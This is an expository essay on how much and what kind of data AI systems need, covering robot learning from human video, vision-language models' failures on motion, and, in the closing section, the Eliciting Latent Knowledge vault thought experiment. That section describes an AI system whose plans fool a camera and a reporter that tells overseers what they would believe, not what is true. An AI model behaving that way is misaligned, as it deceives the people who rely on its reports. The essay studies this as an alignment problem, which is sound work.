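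The recordings contained other useful cues that the networks could not use. The networks received single frames, so they could not follow a pointing finger over time or connect a remark with something that happened a minute earlier. They also received transcripts, which show where each word begins and ends but leave out intonation and emphasis. Lin and colleagues think social cues and longer memory are needed, among other improvements. Networks with these improvements could be tested on the existing videos.

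Vision may also matter less for learning words than LeCun's count of bytes suggests. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) reviews evidence that children blind from birth use words such as "look", "see" and the names of colours appropriately from an early age, and learn grammar on the same timeline as sighted children. They know fewer words for things that people can see but not touch, such as the moon, and their progress varies. Touch, hearing and the way people use words must therefore be able to supply much of what sighted children could get from vision. LeCun's main claim is about understanding the physical world, which blind children also learn about without visual data, though he attributes a similar bandwidth to touch.

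*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that images helped networks learn some aspects of word meaning when text was scarce. With more text, networks trained on text alone did as well or better.

Children may also start with useful inductive biases. Psychologists have proposed one called mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words refer to different things. A learner with this bias would be reluctant to let "hand" and "sand" both mean sand. Such a bias could be short enough to fit in the genome and still greatly reduce the data a child needs, just as forty examples are enough to find a rule if the learner knows it is a parity. Vong and colleagues showed that a network can learn some words without this bias, but they didn't show that children learn without it. Training the same network on the same 61 hours with the bias added would show how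 much it helps.

The recordings are a small sample. Parents chose when to record, and each child in SAYCam had a psychologist as the main caregiver. For S, 3.5 times as much data raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, or about 3.5 points per doubling, though the additional hours mostly showed the same kinds of scenes in the same home. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, but if that rate continued, 16,000 hours would bring accuracy on the 22 concepts to about 85%.

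## Skills from videos of people acting

The networks that learned from a child's camera had the parents' speech as labels, though it seldom matched the picture. A video of someone screwing a lid onto a jar has no labels for what the person did. It shows the hands and the lid moving, but not the commands that reached the muscles, the force of the grip or what the fingertips felt. A robot learning the skill from the video has to get this information elsewhere or do without it.

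### What a video of a jar lid leaves out

The movement is the easiest part to recover. The video shows the path of the wrist and the rotation of the lid, and software can estimate where the fingers are, although the hand often hides some of them.

Grip force is much harder. Suppose the fingers press on the rim of the lid with a total force N. If the coefficient of friction is μ and the lid has radius r, friction lets the hand apply a torque (turning force) of up to μNr. To turn the lid with torque τ without slipping, the person therefore needs

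N ≥ τ/(μr)

For a lid with a radius of 4 cm, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a torque of 2 newton metres, the grip must be at least 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kg. A grip of 150 newtons turns the lid in the same way. Once the lid reaches the end of its thread, the torque can't be seen either, because 2 and 3 newton metres both leave the lid where it is.

The pixels still carry some information about force. Skin turns pale under pressure and a thin plastic lid bends. Even a glass jar deforms slightly, and Davis and colleagues measured movements of a few thousandths of a pixel in high-speed video. But ordinary video is rarely enough to determine the force. It reveals even less about muscle commands, since a person can tense opposing muscles in the forearm without moving the wrist. Sensations appear only through their effects, such as when someone feels the lid slip and grips it harder.

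A robot can hold the jar with any force strong enough to prevent slipping and gentle enough not to break it, so it does not need to copy the person's exact force. It can find a suitable force by trial or with its own sensors. The force information missing from the video matters most when the range of suitable forces is narrow, as it is for an egg.

### Labelling a little and inferring the rest

Researchers can supply the missing actions by recording them for a small amount of video and training a network to infer the rest. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. The researchers found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept about 70,000 hours, discarding parts with on-screen logos or other kinds of play. None of the video came with a record of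 which keys the players pressed.

They then hired people to play while a program logged every key press and mouse movement. They trained an *inverse dynamics model* on 1,962 hours of these recordings. This network receives the frames before and after a moment and infers the action. On new recordings, it got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

Inferring a past action is easier than predicting the next one. If a block has just appeared in front of the player, the player almost certainly placed it, but a player facing an empty field might do many things next. The inverse model needed only about a hundredth as much data as a network that had to predict actions from earlier frames alone. About 100 hours of labelled play, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly enough.

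The inverse model labelled the 70,000 hours of video, and a second network learned to imitate the players. Imitation alone produced a weak player that made 0.19 crafting tables (an early tool) per hour, while the hired players made 5.44. Baker and colleagues then trained it further on videos of the early game and let it practise with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It obtained the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people with the same goal. A network that practised without first learning from video earned almost no reward.

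The practice amounted to about 14 billion frames, or roughly 194,000 hours of play, nearly three times the length of the videos. A single robot would have to work continuously for 22 years to match that.

Minecraft also suits the method because most of the important commands visibly change the screen, and the program uses the same keys and mouse as the players. Suppose researchers instead filmed people wearing force-sensing gloves as they closed jars, and half gripped with 120 newtons and half with 160. If the videos look the same, an inverse model trained to minimise squared error will predict 140 newtons every time, even with more recordings of the same kind.

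### Inventing a code for each change

Latent action models start without recorded actions. An encoder network receives two successive frames and picks one of a small number of codes, for example eight. A decoder network receives the first frame and the code, and has to reproduce the second frame. A choice among eight codes carries at most three bits, far too few to describe a picture, so training favours codes for the changes that help most in predicting the next frame. In videos of jars, one code might represent a clockwise turn and another opening the fingers.

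A system can then learn which code is likely to come next in a given situation, as if the codes were actions. To control anything, it still has to learn which real command corresponds to each code. Edwards and colleagues did this in an early version, described by Baker and colleagues, using a small amount of interaction with the environment. Genie, from Google DeepMind, uses these codes, called latent actions, to let people steer generated video, and LAPA uses them to pretrain robots.

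The codes describe what changed in the picture, which may have little to do with what the person did. When the camera is on someone's head, for example, the biggest change between frames often comes from the head turning. The codes also cannot recover hidden forces. The encoder computes each code from two frames, so two grips of different strength that produce the same frames get the same code.

### Learning to predict before learning to act

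In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) left actions out of most of the training. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict hidden parts, the same approach that taught V-JEPA to tell possible events from impossible ones. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people had operated remotely. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The second network takes an action and the encoder's vectors for the current frame, and predicts the vectors for the next frame.

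To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the goal. Let z be the vectors of the current frame, s the state of the gripper, and z_g the vectors of the goal picture. If P is the network's prediction, the program looks for the action a that minimises

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted vectors and those of the goal. It samples 800 actions, concentrates the next 800 around the best of them, and does this ten times. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and starts again. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan.

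Assran and colleagues tested this system, V-JEPA 2-AC, in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, which learned by imitation from over a million robot recordings and was then trained further on the collection that the 62 hours came from. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
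|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the video helped. A large amount of video is not enough by itself. Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and then on the same robot data, failed every attempt to pick up and place an object. It also took four minutes to plan each action, so its search was much less thorough.

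The robot needed help with longer tasks. For picking up and placing an object, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and the other with the object near its destination. Without such pictures, the program would have to plan many steps ahead, so its prediction errors would accumulate and the number of possible plans would grow exponentially.

The position of the camera also mattered. The network has to work out from the picture which direction is forward for the robot, but the robot's base is often out of view, so the picture may not determine the answer. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

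None of the seven numbers is a force. This matters little for a cup or a box, which tolerates a wide range of grips. But the system would have trouble even representing the goal of a tightly closed jar, because a tight lid looks the same in a picture as one turned just far enough to close.

### Robots trained on first-person video

When a person's hands are in view, researchers can treat the hands' movement as the action. Software tracks the wrist and fingers in video from a head-mounted camera and converts their positions into those of a robot hand. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a network in this way on 20,854 hours of video of people working in homes, shops and workshops. They then trained it on demonstrations of each task by a person operating the robot, usually 100 per task. The tasks included sorting cards, using tongs and unscrewing bottle caps.

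With 1,000 hours of human video, the robot's average score for completing the tasks was 0.30 out of 1. With 20,000 hours, it was 0.71. The error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily as well, according to the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper gives D in hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the amount of video lowers it by about 0.002. The formula must eventually fail, because it gives an error of zero at about 3 million hours, and nobody's movements are perfectly predictable.

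Zheng and colleagues reduced the need for new robot demonstrations by adding an intermediate training stage. For this stage, they recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of the robot doing similar tasks in front of matching cameras. The robot could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and it succeeded 88% of the time. Unscrewing bottle caps required the same number of demonstrations for each of three kinds of bottle, and the robot succeeded 55% of the time. When the researchers left out either the large video collection or the intermediate stage, the robot failed at both tasks.

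The robot recordings may supply some of the missing information about force. The robot's hand receives target angles for its joints, and controllers of this type usually push harder the further a finger is from its target. An operator can therefore make the robot squeeze a cap by setting a target slightly inside it. Human video shows only where the fingers stopped. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that a robot pretrained on wrist movements alone often gripped tools too weakly.

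*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled study, found smaller benefits. It kept about 350 hours of robot data fixed and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of 1,850 hours. The error in predicting where the robot's wrist would move fell by 10 to 20%, but the errors for wrist rotation and fingertips did not fall consistently. In simulated kitchens, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one kind of network and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. These gains amount to 13 and 14 more successes in 240 attempts, and chance could explain either gain taken alone.

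The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since Zheng and colleagues had about eleven times as much human video and tested a real robot. But their formula combines errors for the wrist and the fingers, so it could hide slow progress on the fingers. Small finger movements are a large part of the skill of handling a jar lid, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that hand tracking is too inaccurate to show them, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

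Other studies have measured how much robot data human video can replace. In *HumanNet* (2026), a network first trained on 1,000 hours of human video matched one first trained on 100 hours of robot data, and did slightly better on some tasks. *HumanScale* (2026) reports that errors on robot tasks kept falling as human video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a system called Dyna-2 extended such training to a million hours, and robots performed better as a result. All of these networks also trained on robot data before they controlled a robot.

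Human video can also lower a robot's performance. *EgoWAM* (2026) found that this could happen when a robot was trained to copy human actions directly, because some of the movements were impossible for its body. The video was more useful when the robot was also trained to predict how the scene would change. For example, a robot can learn from watching a person that a lid should end up on a jar, even if it has to turn the lid differently.

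### Copying the brake light

Even a complete record of an expert's actions does not show the reasons for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from a camera inside a car. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network can predict braking very well from this light. But when the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network may not brake for a pedestrian.

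Suppose that in 1,000 frames the driver starts braking ten times and stops braking ten times. A network that repeats whatever the driver did in the previous frame is wrong in only 20 frames, so it is 98% accurate, but it would never start to brake if it were driving.

de Haan and colleagues tested this with two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For the games, they printed a number in the corner of the screen that showed the expert's previous action. In Pong, networks that saw this number predicted the expert's moves on new recordings better than networks that did not, but played worse. The researchers also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with simulated driving, in which giving a network the car's past positions improved its predictions. The car then travelled only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

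The light is a shortcut, so more recordings of the same expert may not expose the problem. The remedy is to find out what happens when the light and the braking no longer occur together. De Haan and colleagues first trained one network that could work with any subset of the features in its input. Pong had 30 features, which gave about a billion subsets. They then had the network play with different subsets and used its total scores to estimate how much each feature helped. After this search, the network played Pong about as well as one that had never seen the number, when both received the picture in the same compressed form.

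The researchers' alternative was to ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions. This worked on the two control tasks with far fewer questions than an established method needed, but it did not work on the Atari games. The researchers think agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the score.

The added number makes the tests somewhat artificial, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out, but similar confusions could easily arise in manipulation. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl, so it may learn to find the cup from the bowl's position. Moving the bowl would reveal the mistake. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) changes the starting situation in this way, without asking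 the expert any questions. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked, which give some indication of what mattered to them.

A person closing a jar stops turning the lid because they feel it resist, and this resistance may be missing from video. A network that receives only video has to rely on something visible, such as the number of turns, and it will stop too early on a jar with a longer thread. Searching through subsets of the visible features cannot identify resistance as the cause if it isn't one of those features. A torque sensor in the robot's wrist would add it to the data.

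### Operating a robot by camera

Some people think the missing sense of touch matters little, because a person can do many tasks by operating two robot arms while seeing only a camera picture. This is a good argument about control, because if a person can close a jar this way, the pictures contain enough information to choose suitable commands, at least for someone with the right knowledge. The operator does not have to read the force from any single frame, because if the gripper slips, the operator sees the lid stay still and squeezes harder.

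The argument is evidence about what a trained system could do with a camera, but it gives little evidence about the data needed to train it. The operator has spent a lifetime handling objects and knows roughly how heavy a full jar is and how a slipping lid behaves. Much of that knowledge came through touch and the operator's own actions, and the argument does not show that anyone could acquire it by watching.

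A better argument for vision is that people can learn unfamiliar video games from the screen alone, without feeling the objects they control. But they bring expectations about ordinary physics, and they can press the buttons and see what each one does, which someone watching another person play cannot do. Minecraft videos likewise became much more useful once a network had some recordings of key presses and could practise.

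Acting can also make a hidden quantity visible. An operator who cannot tell from the picture whether a jar's lid is tight can turn the jar upside down and look for drips.

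## Visible patterns that vision-language models miss

A person operating a robot through a camera can immediately see when the gripper slips on a jar's lid. Vision-language models can miss movements that are just as obvious to people. Sometimes the information is lost before it reaches the language model, and sometimes the language model receives it but doesn't use it.

### From video to answer

A typical system processes a video in five steps.

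1. A program selects some of the frames. If each frame becomes 500 vectors, a minute of video at 30 frames a second takes 900,000 of them, but at one frame a second it takes only 30,000. Skipping frames saves computation and loses whatever happens in between. *TimeBlind* (2026) used one frame a second in tests of GPT-5, and *Animation2Code* (2026) gave five models two frames a second.
2. A vision encoder divides each frame into patches, often 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. According to *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), open video models generally use contrastive encoders, which learn by matching images with text. It can take 196 bits to describe a patch of 196 black and white pixels exactly, but captions rarely depend on such detail, so an encoder has little reason to keep it.
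3. A small network, often a single layer, projects these vectors into the form that the language model accepts.
4. The language model processes the vectors through attention, which lets each position look up information at earlier positions. The image usually comes before the question, so the model processes the image without access to the question.
5. The model computes its answer at the last position, from whatever attention has copied there.

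The language model cannot recover information that sampling, encoding and projection discard. It can also fail to use information that it does receive. That information may remain in the image tokens (the vectors at the image's positions in the sequence) and never reach the position where the model computes its answer.

### Shapes made of moving noise

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpookyBench, a collection of 451 videos whose content is visible only through motion. To hide a word, a program fills the letters with a pattern of random black and white dots that moves up, and fills the rest of the frame with another random pattern that moves down at the same speed. People can see the word while the video plays, but not when they pause it. The collection has 210 videos of words, 184 of objects and 57 of moving scenes. In the videos of scenes, dots move in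 some parts of the scene and stay still in the rest.

When the dots are one pixel wide, a single frame contains no information about the word, because the same frame could belong to a clip of any word. In clips with dots two or three pixels wide, a frame might contain faint clues where the two grids of dots don't line up.

Comparing two successive frames helps separate the letters from the background. Inside the letters, each pixel of the new frame equals the pixel v rows below it in the old frame, except near the edges. Outside the letters, these two pixels match only by chance, half the time if black and white are equally common. Neither pixel is informative alone, as with the exclusive or of two bits. A program that checks ten successive pairs of frames will wrongly count about one background pixel in 1,024 as part of the word, and with twenty pairs, about one in a million. It needs more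 frames if one colour is much more common, and it has to try several values of v.

Six people identified 98% of the videos on average. All 29 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%, even though the prompts explained that the answer was in the motion. The models had to answer in their own words, so guessing would also have scored about 0%. The test therefore cannot distinguish weak perception of the shapes from none. But the answers gave no sign of partial success. Qwen models, for example, kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video showed.

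In a further test, three people watched 120 of the videos at lower frame rates. They identified 95.6% at 30 frames a second, 59.4% at 10, 12.8% at 5 and none at 1. A model that receives one frame a second is therefore attempting a task that people also fail. Such frames can still contain information about the shapes, because they show shifted copies of the same noise, and a program could search for larger shifts.

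Upadhyay and colleagues also tested four models at rates from 1 to 30 frames a second, and all four scored 0% at every rate. The researchers conclude that frame sampling doesn't explain the gap. It cannot be the whole explanation for these models, but it could still be one of several obstacles, because raising the frame rate wouldn't improve scores if another obstacle remained.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

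Simple motion analysis recovers many of the shapes. Upadhyay and colleagues used the Farneback method, a standard way of estimating how each part of a picture moves between frames. They then drew the boundaries between regions that moved differently on top of the noise. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with these boundaries added.

| Model | Words | Objects | Moving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
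| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0 | 70.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 83.3 | 3.5 |

The clips therefore contain the information, a feasible procedure can extract it, and the language models can often name a shape once it is visible in a still picture. Moving scenes remained almost unreadable to the models, though people identified about 94% of them, because limbs and other parts move in different directions and break up the boundaries.

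The researchers then fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 100, 400 or 1,100 videos, making 30 passes through the data each time. Both models still scored 0% on the test videos. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models have "a fundamental architectural inability" to process information conveyed only by motion.

Two open models with seven or eight billion weights are too little evidence for that conclusion. A network can fail to learn something its architecture can compute, as networks do with parity. This task is similar because a model that has learned to remember the dots in one frame, but not yet to compare them with the next, predicts the hidden word no better than before. Labelling each region of the picture with its direction of motion might help, as labelling each line's slope did in the experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

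The encoder's weights could also cause the failure. Fine-tuning often leaves the encoder unchanged. If it does, and the encoder discards the positions of individual dots, further training of the language model cannot recover them. An encoder with the same architecture but different training might preserve those positions.

In a separate experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues trained two vision models that have no language model, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, to distinguish clips with a hidden shape from pure noise. Neither did much better than chance, even on the videos used to train them. DINOv3's failure is not surprising because it encodes each frame separately. V-JEPA 2 can compare frames, so its failure is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. But the input was only 256 by 256 pixels. If the researchers shrank the whole picture to that size, each new pixel combined about eight old ones,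 which would blur the smallest dots. They also report a score of 0% for Qwen3-VL-8B on this task. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the model may have failed to give usable answers.

Upadhyay and colleagues cite work by Tangemann and colleagues in which a model of motion processing in the brain matched people at separating moving dots from their background, while 40 deep networks designed to measure motion failed. Those networks compare frames, so an architecture that can do this is not sufficient, and the training or the finer details of the design must matter too.

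### Newer models, with and without code

Nobody appears to have published SpookyBench scores for models released in 2026, but there are results from similar tests. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 600 CAPTCHA-style puzzles, each with a three-second video and six possible answers. The videos show text made of drifting dots, a rotating object, or a person's movements reduced to points of light, all against a background of other moving dots. People solved 99.6% of the puzzles. The best AI agent solved 16.8%, about the same as guessing. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

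The agents viewed the web page through screenshots. A single screenshot of drifting dots does not show the text, so the browser test is weak evidence of how these models would do with the whole video. Zhang and colleagues concluded from a control version without the background dots that the moving camouflage was the main difficulty. But removing the background also makes the shape visible in a still picture, so the control does not show whether the agents failed because they perceive motion poorly or because they were missing frames.

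Reports about Ghost Font, a tool by the designer Eric Lu that writes messages in moving dots, are less systematic but cover newer models. According to Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*, Lu found that neither Claude Fable nor GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could read the text. ChatGPT and Gemini found only a decoy message when Creative Bloq tried them. Some users said they had guided models to the hidden message by explaining how the font works, and Fast Company Middle East reports that users found a prompt that worked.

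SpookyBench's prompts also explained the trick, but the models still failed. The later chatbots may have been better at using the explanation, or they may have run code. A model with access to the video file and a programming tool could compare successive frames in a few lines of code, even if its vision encoder registered no motion. Coding agents do well on many other visual problems. In *Solve Vision with Code* (2026), three of them averaged between 0.89 and 0.92 on 100 tasks, such as sorting shapes and completing symmetrical patterns.

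Success with code would show that the system could extract the hidden shape, even if its vision encoder still missed it. A fair test would give the same model the same clips with neither code nor the explanation, with each alone, and with both. If code helped only when the model also received the explanation, the remaining difficulty would be recognising what kind of problem the noise presents.

Models also have trouble with more ordinary motion. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people identified the direction of a camera's movement 98% of the time. Eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. Guessing would score 16.7%.

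### Information left in the image tokens

In noise clips, the encoder may never capture the shape, but models can also fail when the encoder has captured what the question asks about. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu et al., 2025) compared vision-language models with direct readouts from the models' own encoders. For example, a readout can match a point in one photograph with one of four points in another by choosing the point whose vector is most similar, without using a language model. According to the summary in *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026), the readouts beat the complete models on tasks that depend mainly on vision. Fu and colleagues attributed the gap to the way language models use visual information.

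Such a gap shows that the encoder's output contains the answer, but the projection could still lose it. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, tested the image tokens after the projection. They used the tokens' values, the vectors that attention copies from those positions, to outline and match objects. The table gives the scores for LLaVA-OneVision 7B, where higher is better. The first column is for the original encoder, before it was trained as part of the complete model.

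| Task | Original encoder | Retrained encoder, after projection | Best values in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline an object after five examples | 27.3 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Outline an object shared by several images | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Outline objects of a named class | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Outline an object from a description | 61.7 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Match points on similar objects | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
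| Follow an object through a video | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

Retraining and projection lowered the score on all six tasks, so they either removed visual information or made it harder to read. The language model then made the information more usable, which raised every score. The size of this improvement is uncertain because Liu and colleagues report the best result from all layers and attention heads (units that each perform one kind of lookup), and the best of many results will be somewhat too high by chance.

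For outlining objects, the values improved through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and then got sharply worse, perhaps because later layers are used mainly to produce text. Information that is easy to read in the middle layers may therefore be much harder to read near the output.

Liu and colleagues also found that on 33.3% of the questions about artistic style in the BLINK benchmark, the language model contained the correct information but gave the wrong answer. Some of these cases could be coincidence, because if the readout and the model both guessed independently on questions with two options, the readout would be right and the model wrong a quarter of the time.

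One tested remedy is to put text before the image so that the image tokens can draw on the text, which they can't do in the usual order. This improved the visual information on three tasks, including matching points and outlining described objects.

### Matching shapes across two images

Zhang studied this kind of failure in more detail, using questions that each show two images. The first image has a marked location, and the model has to choose which of four candidates in the second matches it. Guessing would score 25%.

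In the simplest version, both images contain the same four squiggles in different positions. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of questions correctly, while a probe on its activations at the answer position got 64%. A model can also lose points by choosing one letter too often, so Zhang corrected the outputs for this bias, but a gap of 21 points remained. Comparing the marked regions directly gave 100%, but this is weak evidence about the language model, because the matching shapes are identical pixel for pixel and the encoder's output already separates them perfectly.

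Using shapes that have names improved both the model's and the probe's accuracy but hardly changed the gap between them. This counts against an earlier explanation that models cannot match shapes without names. Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked shape and find the letter beside a named shape. Given its accuracy on these two steps, it should have answered about 82% of the questions correctly, but it managed only 63%.

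Zhang then tested whether the model used the answer the probe had found. Removing or amplifying the part of the activations that encoded it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The model therefore encoded the answer but did not use it, at least in the form the probe could read.

The failure was different when the model had to match the same part across images of two different objects of the same kind, such as two dogs. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.8%, and a probe at the answer position did no better. Readouts from the image tokens beat that probe by 14 to 26 points in the three models tested, so the information was in the image tokens but did not reach the answer position.

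Since the encoder processes each image separately, the comparison must happen in the language model. Zhang found 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B that perform most of it. Redistributing these heads' attention across the first image lowered accuracy by 15 to 32 points on the squiggles and on photographs of the same scene. Doing the same to other heads lowered it by at most 7 points.

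Training only these heads, which contain 0.02% of the model's weights, raised accuracy on matching parts of different objects by 25 to 28 points. The improvement carried over to other benchmarks. Training weights throughout the model raised accuracy further, and 21 to 51% of that gain came from changes in the same heads' attention. Training the heads alone does not change the encoder, so the improvement is strong evidence that the language model caused much of the original shortfall in accuracy.

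### Unused or not yet computed

A readout may also fail because the model has not yet computed the answer from information it has. *ORDO* (2026) describes models trained on questions that depend on the order of frames, with the vision encoder frozen. The researchers then used probes to tell whether objects in 164 clips were speeding up or slowing down.

In two models, probes on the video tokens were already right 84% and 80% of the time before this training, and 87% and 85% afterwards. Training mainly brought the information to the answer position, and the models' own accuracy rose to 90% and 84%. In another model, probes on the frozen encoder's features were right only 53% of the time, close to chance, but after training, probes on the video tokens reached 86% and the model's own answers were 90% correct. The encoder must have passed on enough information about the motion, but the language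 model had to learn to compute the answer from it.

*V-JEPA-LM* cites similar work in which video models encode the direction of motion but don't use it in their answers, and training at the projection helps. *SPOD* (2026) offers weaker evidence that video models underuse information about time. It found that activations in the middle layers are sensitive to how much a frame differs from the others, but a model could register such differences without encoding the order of events.

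In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) found another case in which the model had not computed a useful representation. They gave language models code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in random order, and asked how many of each shape the picture would contain. The coordinates in the code determine the answer. Models trained to process images did well when shown the picture, but when given only the code, they did no better than the same models before visual training. Probing also revealed no more visual structure in their activations than before that training.

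To fix this, Singh and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict, from the code, the activations it would have had if given the picture. Although the training included no counts, the model then counted much more accurately, even for pictures with more shapes than those used in training.

### When the language model compensates

Language models can also make up for weak visual features. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three models with CLIP encoders identified parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. Many body parts are hard to identify in isolation, so the researchers kept the image patches showing a part from drawing on the rest of the image.

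Doing this only in the language model left the part almost as easy to identify, but doing it in both the encoder and the language model made identification much worse. When it was done only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss by supplying the missing context.

The results are consistent with those of Zhang and of Liu and colleagues, because even with attention blocked in the encoder, the patches showing the rest of the cat still reached the language model, which could connect them with the ear. If the encoder had discarded the pixels that distinguish an ear from a paw, the language model could only have guessed from context. Takishita and colleagues also measured how strongly the activations suggested the right word, not whether the model would give it as its answer.

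*SemVink* (2025) tested models on optical illusions in which a large hidden figure emerges from a detailed picture. The models missed the figure at full size but recognised it when the researchers shrank the picture, so the full-size picture must also have contained the information needed to recognise it. The researchers think the fine detail had taken up most of the models' attention.

### Telling loss from non-use

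If two videos with different answers produce the same vectors for the language model, no later training can teach it to tell them apart. Identical vectors are the clearest proof that information was lost. This happens when an agent takes one screenshot of one-pixel dots drifting in opposite directions, because a single frame doesn't show motion.

Researchers can test whether information has survived in the projected vectors by training a readout on them, or by training the language model while keeping the encoder and projection fixed. Success on new examples by either method shows that the vectors held the information, but failure by both doesn't show that it was lost. If a readout succeeds but the model fails, an edit like Zhang's can show whether the model uses what the readout found.

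By this standard, models fail to match parts of different objects or judge whether something speeds up largely because they don't use or compute the answer, since training inside the language model repaired much of the problem. The cause of the failure on SpookyBench at full frame rate is still undecided. One way to settle it would be to train a readout on the projected vectors of two successive frames to tell whether the dots in each patch moved up or down. The program that makes the clips can supply this label for every patch, so the readout would not have to learn the motion from the hidden word alone. If the readout succeeded, the encoder had kept enough detail and the later stages would need the training. If it failed but the same kind of readout worked on the pixels of those two frames, the encoder or the projection probably lost the information.

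## A camera watching a vault: when labels do not settle the question

The program that draws drifting dots records which way each dot moves, so researchers can always label those clips correctly. In other cases, nobody has the correct label. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which people can check an answer only by looking at a video, and the video may not show what really happened. The report sets out the approach of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI safe.

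A vault contains a diamond, a camera and a lot of machinery that an AI system operates to stop thieves. The system's main part, the predictor, takes the camera's recent video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people, then carries it out. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others lose it while the video still looks good, for instance because a thief has put a screen in front of the lens. People cannot follow the more complicated sequences, so they would approve both kinds.

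To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief puts up the screen, the predictor must somehow take the screen into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore think the predictor would, in some sense, know that the camera no longer shows the room. They consider training a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on clips simple enough that people can be sure of the answer.

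### Two reporters with the same score

At least two reporters would do well on such clips. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

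Suppose people label 1,000 clips in which the camera is truthful, and later another 50 in which the thief's screen hides an empty pedestal.

| Clips | Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | In the vault | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 400 | Stolen | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| 50 | Stolen | Diamond | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

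Both reporters match every label on the first 1,000 clips, so those labels provide no evidence for one over the other, and a million more clips of the same kind wouldn't either. Adding the last 50 clips favors the wrong reporter, because people label them incorrectly. The human simulator then matches all 1,050 labels, while the direct translator matches only 1,000. The direct translator is the one that answers correctly on all 1,050 clips, but nobody in the story has the correct answers to check this.

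A network that diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's marker is easier to catch, because doctors at another hospital can diagnose their patients without the marker. In the vault, the reporters give different answers only on clips that people label wrongly. The fault lies in the task specification, because people want to know whether the diamond is there, but their labels fit the question "Would a person watching this think the diamond is there?" at least as well. The diamond's location may be encoded in the predictor and easy to read, but the labels do not identify it as the thing to report.

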